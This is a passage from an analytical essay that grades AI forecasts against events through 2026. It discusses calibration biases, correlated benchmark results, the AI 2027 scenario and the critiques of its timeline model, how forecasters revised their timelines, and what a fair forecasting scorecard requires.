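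| Green technology | Tournament | Too high, with experts highest |
| Technology events in general | Markets and Metaculus | Too high |
| Public concern about technology | AI Digest respondents | Too high |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters | About right so far |

Much of this table fits the explanation that forecasters expected moderate change almost everywhere, so they were too low on quantities that were growing several-fold a year and too high on those that barely moved. Alternatively, they may have misjudged AI in particular. Someone who accepts the first explanation should check each quantity's own growth rate, while someone who accepts the second might raise every forecast about AI, including forecasts of its effect on jobs. The employment and public-concern results favour the first, though there are only a few of them.

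The best December 2024 evidence on experts in general agrees with the benchmark evidence. Todd cites a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI solving a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By his account, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd, who had followed the field more closely than most, had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

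### Questions that settle early

The way questions resolve biases some of this record. A question such as "Will AI do X by the end of 2030?" can resolve in 2026 only if AI has already done X, because it can't resolve "no" until the end of 2030.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of 20 such questions and is perfectly calibrated, so that six of the events will happen, spread evenly over the five years from 2026 to 2030. By the end of 2028, three or four will have happened. Anyone who scores only the resolved questions at that point will find that all of those events happened, and will conclude that the forecaster badly underestimated AI. By the end of 2030, six of the 20 will have happened, which matches the 30% forecasts. In Rubin's terms, the unresolved answers are missing not at random.

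*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows this effect in real data, using 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events (1.7%) had settled early, with their scheduled dates still in the future, yet removing them visibly changed the calibration curve.

The tournament's Olympiad question asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it could settle by mid-2025 only if AI had won. Excluding that question raises the average probability that superforecasters gave to the AI results from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' average from 24.6% to 30%. The researchers' date of 2054 and the panel's forecasts for 2026 and 2030 have the same problem. In October 2026, a scorekeeper could already tell that a year-end forecast was too low, but had to wait until December to tell that one was too high.

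The AI Digest results are free of this bias because every question had the same deadline and the organisers scored them after it had passed. These results are also the most favourable to the forecasters. So almost everyone has probably underestimated AI progress over the last few years, but the strongest-looking evidence exaggerates the size of the error.

### How few independent results there are

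The other difficulty is that AI results arrive together. When a new method makes models better at mathematics, it usually makes them better at programming too, and Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are strongly correlated. If n results each have correlation ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7. Fifty benchmarks would be worth just under 2, so adding more questions about the same year of AI progress hardly helps.

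The verdict on the tournament depends on whether the three benchmark results were independent. Superforecasters gave them probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. If the results were independent, the chance of all three occurring would be about 1 in 740, which would be damning. If they all depended on one thing, such as whether language models kept improving quickly after 2022, the chance could be as high as 7.2%, and well-calibrated forecasters will have a miss like that about once in every 14 tries. The experts' equivalent figures are 1 in 43 and 21%. The experts clearly understood AI better if the results were independent, but if the results were correlated, the experts were only somewhat less surprised by a single development.

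The forecasters' errors are probably closer to correlated than independent, so the record can't support a ranking of superforecasters against experts on AI or a reliable factor for adjusting next year's forecasts. A correction based on 2023 to 2026 would come from a single period of acceleration, and applying it after progress slowed would produce the opposite error.

Market data have the same problem on a larger scale, because thousands of trades on one election are all scored against a single result. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* compared the calibration of large and small trades in political contracts. On Polymarket, the difference looked statistically significant until the analysis grouped trades from the same market together.

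## The track record of published AI timelines

Individuals and small teams also publish AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level, such as automating AI research. These should be easier to grade than a crowd's forecasts because a named author gives a date and explains it, but few of the dates have arrived, and the authors have done much of the grading themselves.

### Older predictions

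In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction. They found little difference between experts' and non-experts' predictions, or between predictions that had already failed and those whose dates had not yet passed.

In surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for human-level AI, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, moved from 2061 to 2047. Nearly all of that change came between 2022, when the median was still 2060, and 2023. In 2023 Grace and her colleagues also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the median answer was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so most of the 69-year gap between the two answers probably comes from how the questions were worded. It is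 too early to check any of these forecasts.

### *AI 2027* against events

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by one of the co-authors on Astral Codex Ten, gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and suggests treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

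On that reading, events should run slower than the story about four times in five, so a slower pace doesn't mean the forecast failed. The authors' medians for strong AGI are a better standard. In the story, strong AGI arrives about 29 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median of 2028 implies that events move at roughly 74% of the story's speed, and the 2031 median of two co-authors implies about 39%.

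Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of *AI 2027*'s five authors, graded its 2025 predictions in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. That is a little slower than Kokotajlo's median implied and much faster than the 2031 medians implied.

| Quantity | In the story | What happened |
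|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs), mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. They averaged within categories first because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Treating all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 65%, the story's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, compared with about May 2027 to June 2028 at 84%.

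Their worst grade was for AI software R&D uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. It had advanced at 17% of the forecast pace. The blog Second Thoughts cited that figure as a reason for doubt. Both authors replied in the comments that nobody can observe uplift directly, and that they had since lowered their estimate of what it had been in April 2025.

The choice of baseline matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose forecasters first estimated uplift at 1.3 in April 2025 and expected it to reach 1.6 by early 2026. They now think it was 1.1 in April 2025 and has reached 1.35. Measured from the original baseline, uplift has risen by 0.05, or 17% of the expected 0.3 gain. Measured from the revised baseline, it has risen by 0.25, or 83%. The 17% figure is right for judging whether uplift reached the forecast level, and the 83% figure is better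 for judging how fast it grew.

Outsiders graded the story more favorably. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from autumn 2025, found events about a month behind. A one-month delay in the first six months is a pace of about 83%, which would make an event due in December 2027 about six months late. Another outsider has tracked 53 of the predictions and, about a year after publication, counted 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. So 27 of 53 (51%) were confirmed, ahead or on track, or 27 of 31 (87%) if the emerging and not yet testable ones are excluded.

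By the end of 2026, two of the forecasters' most important grades had reversed. In February, METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their model, which reaches about three work weeks by the end of 2026. In November, METR's figure was about one work week at a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is shorter still, so progress on this measure is now well behind the forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from METR's assessment of Anthropic, that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the forecasters' scenario. A closely related quantity had earlier been graded at 17%.

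Revenue has also kept up with the story, which predicted that the leading company would be making $55 billion a year by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion by July, so at least one of them had reached $50 billion. The story's clearest recent miss is its prediction that China's government would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026.

Naam reaches a much harsher verdict by comparing the story with AI's performance on real work inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in the story were 111 times longer than those OpenAI measured on its internal work and 114 times longer than Google's. This gap is a good reason not to read the story's task lengths as a description of everyday research. It is a less fair test of the forecast, which extended METR's trend on well-specified coding tasks.

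The central prediction, that an AI will outperform the best human programmers by March 2027, is not yet due. The grades so far cover the period in which the scenario mostly continues existing trends, and accurate predictions for that period are limited evidence for the sudden acceleration that follows.

### The model behind the dates

Statistical models accompanied the story. In June 2025, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a computational physicist, argued that they had little support in data. The main dispute concerned the shape of the curve for time horizons. In the original model, Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth was superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, then n doublings take

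D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

This never exceeds 10 × D, however large n is. If the first doubling takes five months, the time horizon becomes infinite within 50 months, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of 170 hours (about one working month).

| Starting horizon | Steady doubling every 5 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 months | 27 months |
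| 1 minute | 67 months | 38 months |
| 1 second | 96 months | 43 months |

Making today's AI 3,600 times less capable delays the target by 59 months if capability doubles at a steady rate, but by only 16 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. This is what critics meant when they called the model insensitive to data. The forecast depended mostly on the 10% figure, which the modellers chose by judgment.

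Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, conceded that a graph they had shared was not typical of the model's output, that one argument for superexponential growth was weak, and that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. But they defended the superexponential curve, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day ones. They also thought it better to guess at an important factor than to leave it out. They said that even a purely exponential trend would leave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

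*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the disagreement to how closely a model must match past data. Lifland's argument about very long tasks is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has already begun or how strong it is. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another modeller who had tried the code describes setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious. The critics were right that the graphs made the forecasts look more like measurements than they were. Events in 2026 can't confirm the curve, because METR's November acceleration came from a different quantity.

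### Later, then earlier

The authors have changed their forecasts often, and they publish the changes.

| Date | Whose forecast | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion, median 2027 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion, median 2028 |
| December 2025 | The team's new model | Full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than in the old model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Full automation of coding, median mid-2028 instead of late 2029 |
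| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI that can replace all human AI researchers, 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update | AI that can replace all human AI researchers, likely during 2027 |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the December delay to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. The April change comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The milestone also changed between rows, so they don't form a single series.

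Every revision up to December 2025 moved the forecast later, and every revision since has moved it earlier. Forecasters should make a revision as soon as they can foresee it, so a long run of revisions in one direction can be a sign of adjusting too slowly. There are too few revisions here to prove that, but other forecasters show the same pattern. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* lowered the odds of AI automating its own research before 2028. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 had beaten expectations, and that Opus 4.6 had then beaten the raised expectations.

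### Forecasts built on private numbers

The August forecast shows how much a timeline can depend on figures that outsiders can't check. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred a method that starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They assume that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches about 20, where AI could replace the programmers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, after weighing these sources:

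| Evidence | Uplift | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial with open-source developers | 1.04 to 1.2, probably too low | The public, from METR's results |
| An estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for all AI research labour | 1.7 | People who have seen the private estimate |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 4 | Anthropic |

With current uplift u and Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months, the wait is 5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1)) months. Starting from August 2026, an uplift of 2 gives May 2028. The survey's uplift of 4 gives September 2027, and the trial's uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029, 20 months later.

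The authors argued that staff who exaggerate by a constant amount still reveal the growth rate, which is true if they inflate the excess over 1 by a constant factor. But staff may exaggerate more as they become more enthusiastic about the tools. METR (2026) had already judged an earlier Anthropic survey to be weak evidence in its May review.

METR's November assessment then changed the forecasts more than any public benchmark had. From METR's findings, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect AI that can replace human AI researchers during 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, while the original model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. That last figure deserves the least trust, because it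 comes from the few runs that happened to be right in a model that had just predicted badly.

Cotra also inferred that if AI doubled the overall pace, it sped up algorithmic progress by perhaps 2 to 3 times, because growth in computing power supplies part of the total. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrived at roughly 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. Squaring magnifies any error in the first estimate. If algorithmic progress has sped up by 1.5 times, squaring gives a labour speed-up of only 2.25 times.

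Davidson (2026) also moved strongly towards earlier dates in *Updates from METR report*. Mowshowitz thinks AI that can replace human AI researchers is somewhat less than 50% likely in 2027 and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks they should have updated sooner, noting that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks before METR's report. Greenblatt had expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for the year. So forecasters were surprised partly because they had not used public information.

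The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a different reading of the same trend. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The industry's frontier did not speed up twice, so Anthropic may have made a one-time gain from the same training method, a year after OpenAI. METR had internal evidence that AI was contributing but could not publish most of it, so outsiders can't rule out this reading. If it is right, many of November's revisions went too far.

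### Other dated forecasts

**Cotra's 2026 forecasts.** On 14 January, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year (see the first section). In a Planned Obsolescence post on 5 March, Cotra called this much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. METR measured about 40 hours in November. So far the January median is closer, being too low by a factor of 1.7, while the March guess is too high by a factor of at least 2.5. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and the true horizon may exceed the measured one, but the episode is a reason to be wary of large revisions after a single strong model.

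Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026. With less than a month left, this looks likely to resolve "no", as most 10% forecasts should.

Cotra's older and better-known forecast, a 2020 report that compared AI training with the computation in human brains, contained a larger error. According to Scott Alexander's retrospective, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Cotra forecast spending and hardware prices roughly correctly, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the forecast 30%. Over five years, that compounds to about 243-fold progress instead of less than fourfold. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one paper about one image-recognition task.

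*Situational Awareness*, an essay published in June 2024 by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. An independent scorecard two years later covered eight of its major predictions. It listed three as on track (AI outperforming college graduates at knowledge work, the growth of effective compute, and huge investment), one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge.

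The prediction the scorecard marked wrong was that openly available models would fade. It put the best of them three to six months behind the frontier. The scorecard's owner acknowledged that the essay could be read more narrowly, as predicting that the very best models would stay private, which they have, but chose the broader reading because the essay's policy conclusions depend on it. A commenter objected that open models are far behind and that investors clearly see a lasting advantage in private ones. The owner had also said what would reverse the verdict, which makes the grade easy to dispute. The scorecard listed revenue as well behind the essay's sketch of $100 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that total a few months later, which satisfies the sketch only if the figure was for several companies combined.

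The annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions for the next year, and the next edition grades them. By the report's own grading, 33 of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The predictions were most accurate on what companies would do (75% with half credit, in a July analysis) and least accurate on geopolitics and investment (38% each).

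Many of the missed predictions came true after their deadline. For example, a 2023 prediction gave one year for someone to spend over $1 billion training a single model, and it took longer. The authors never change a verdict or a prediction's original wording, which is good practice. But the predictions carry no probabilities, so a score of 48% could be excellent for long shots or poor for safe bets. The score also depends on how partial hits are counted. Of the ten predictions from 2025, two were hits and five were partial, so the score is 20%, 45% or 70% if partial hits get no credit, half credit or full credit.

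**Anthropic's "powerful AI".** Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI systems about as capable as Nobel laureates in most fields would exist by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research defined this prediction more precisely and gave it a 6% chance of coming true. He thought it would require time horizons to double in less than a month, and they have been doubling about every 3.6 months.

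The prediction's deadline has not passed, so its outcome is not yet known. METR found in the autumn that AI could not yet do the most important parts of model training on its own. The prediction will probably fail under Greenblatt's definition, but people will be able to argue either way under Anthropic's looser wording. According to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, Amodei later said powerful AI was one or two years away, a range that extends past the original deadline.

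### How grading goes wrong

Forecasters who grade themselves aren't always lenient. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose an estimate of 65% of the predicted pace when a defensible method gave 84%, and reported both. Their August update raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, partly because of new data such as revenue. But it also dropped the late-2025 compute predictions and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the bad miss on SWE-Bench Verified. They disclosed this, but readers can't tell how much of the rise came from the deletions. After their prediction about public concern over AI became their biggest error, they also wondered whether they should have measured that concern differently.

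Other predictions are left out of the count because the data needed to grade them is undisclosed. The forecasters did not grade their prediction of the largest Chinese company's computing power because they knew too little about its current level. In February, they guessed, with very wide uncertainty, that no company had done a much larger training run than GPT-4.5's, so any grade for a prediction about training run size would also be a guess.

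Unclear forecasts can be hard to check even when the facts are public. AI Futures Project noted on its blog that companies now update their models frequently, as its story had described. One reader had taken the story to mean daily or weekly retraining and would have graded the prediction a B. Another asked when two of the fictional models were due, because the website and a widely shared graph seemed to give different dates.

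Revising forecasts can also hide failures. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance every January that AI will automate AI research within two years, replacing the previous year's forecast. After ten years without success, nine of the forecasts have expired or are about to, but the current one is always still open. Scoring each version separately would give every expired forecast a Brier score of 0.49. Forecasters are right to revise, but their old forecasts should still count.

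### What a fair scorecard needs

A fair scorecard starts with claims that the author fixes on publication day, each with a probability, a deadline and a named source for the answer. For a scenario, the author should also state how likely events are to run faster or slower than the story. Otherwise, if events move at 65% of the scenario's pace, readers can't tell whether the forecast missed or the author expected roughly that pace.

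The grader should keep every dated version, wait for each deadline before counting misses, and show how the result changes with the choice of denominator. Someone other than the author should grade the forecasts, or at least someone who disagrees with the author should check the grades. The AI Futures Project's bounties are a cheap way to get outside checks, since titotal found errors that the authors had missed.

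Each forecast also needs a simple baseline for comparison, which for time horizons is the existing trend. Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours for year-end was closer to the measured 40 hours than METR's slow trend since 2019, but the trend since 2023 was closest.

The scorecard should label each input as public, privately reported or guessed, and mark grades based on private figures as provisional. Within nine months, the uplift grade went from 17% of the predicted pace to five months ahead on a related measure. That change reflected both real progress and forecasters learning what Anthropic already knew. If Anthropic publishes the redacted evidence, graders should rescore the February, August and November forecasts against it.
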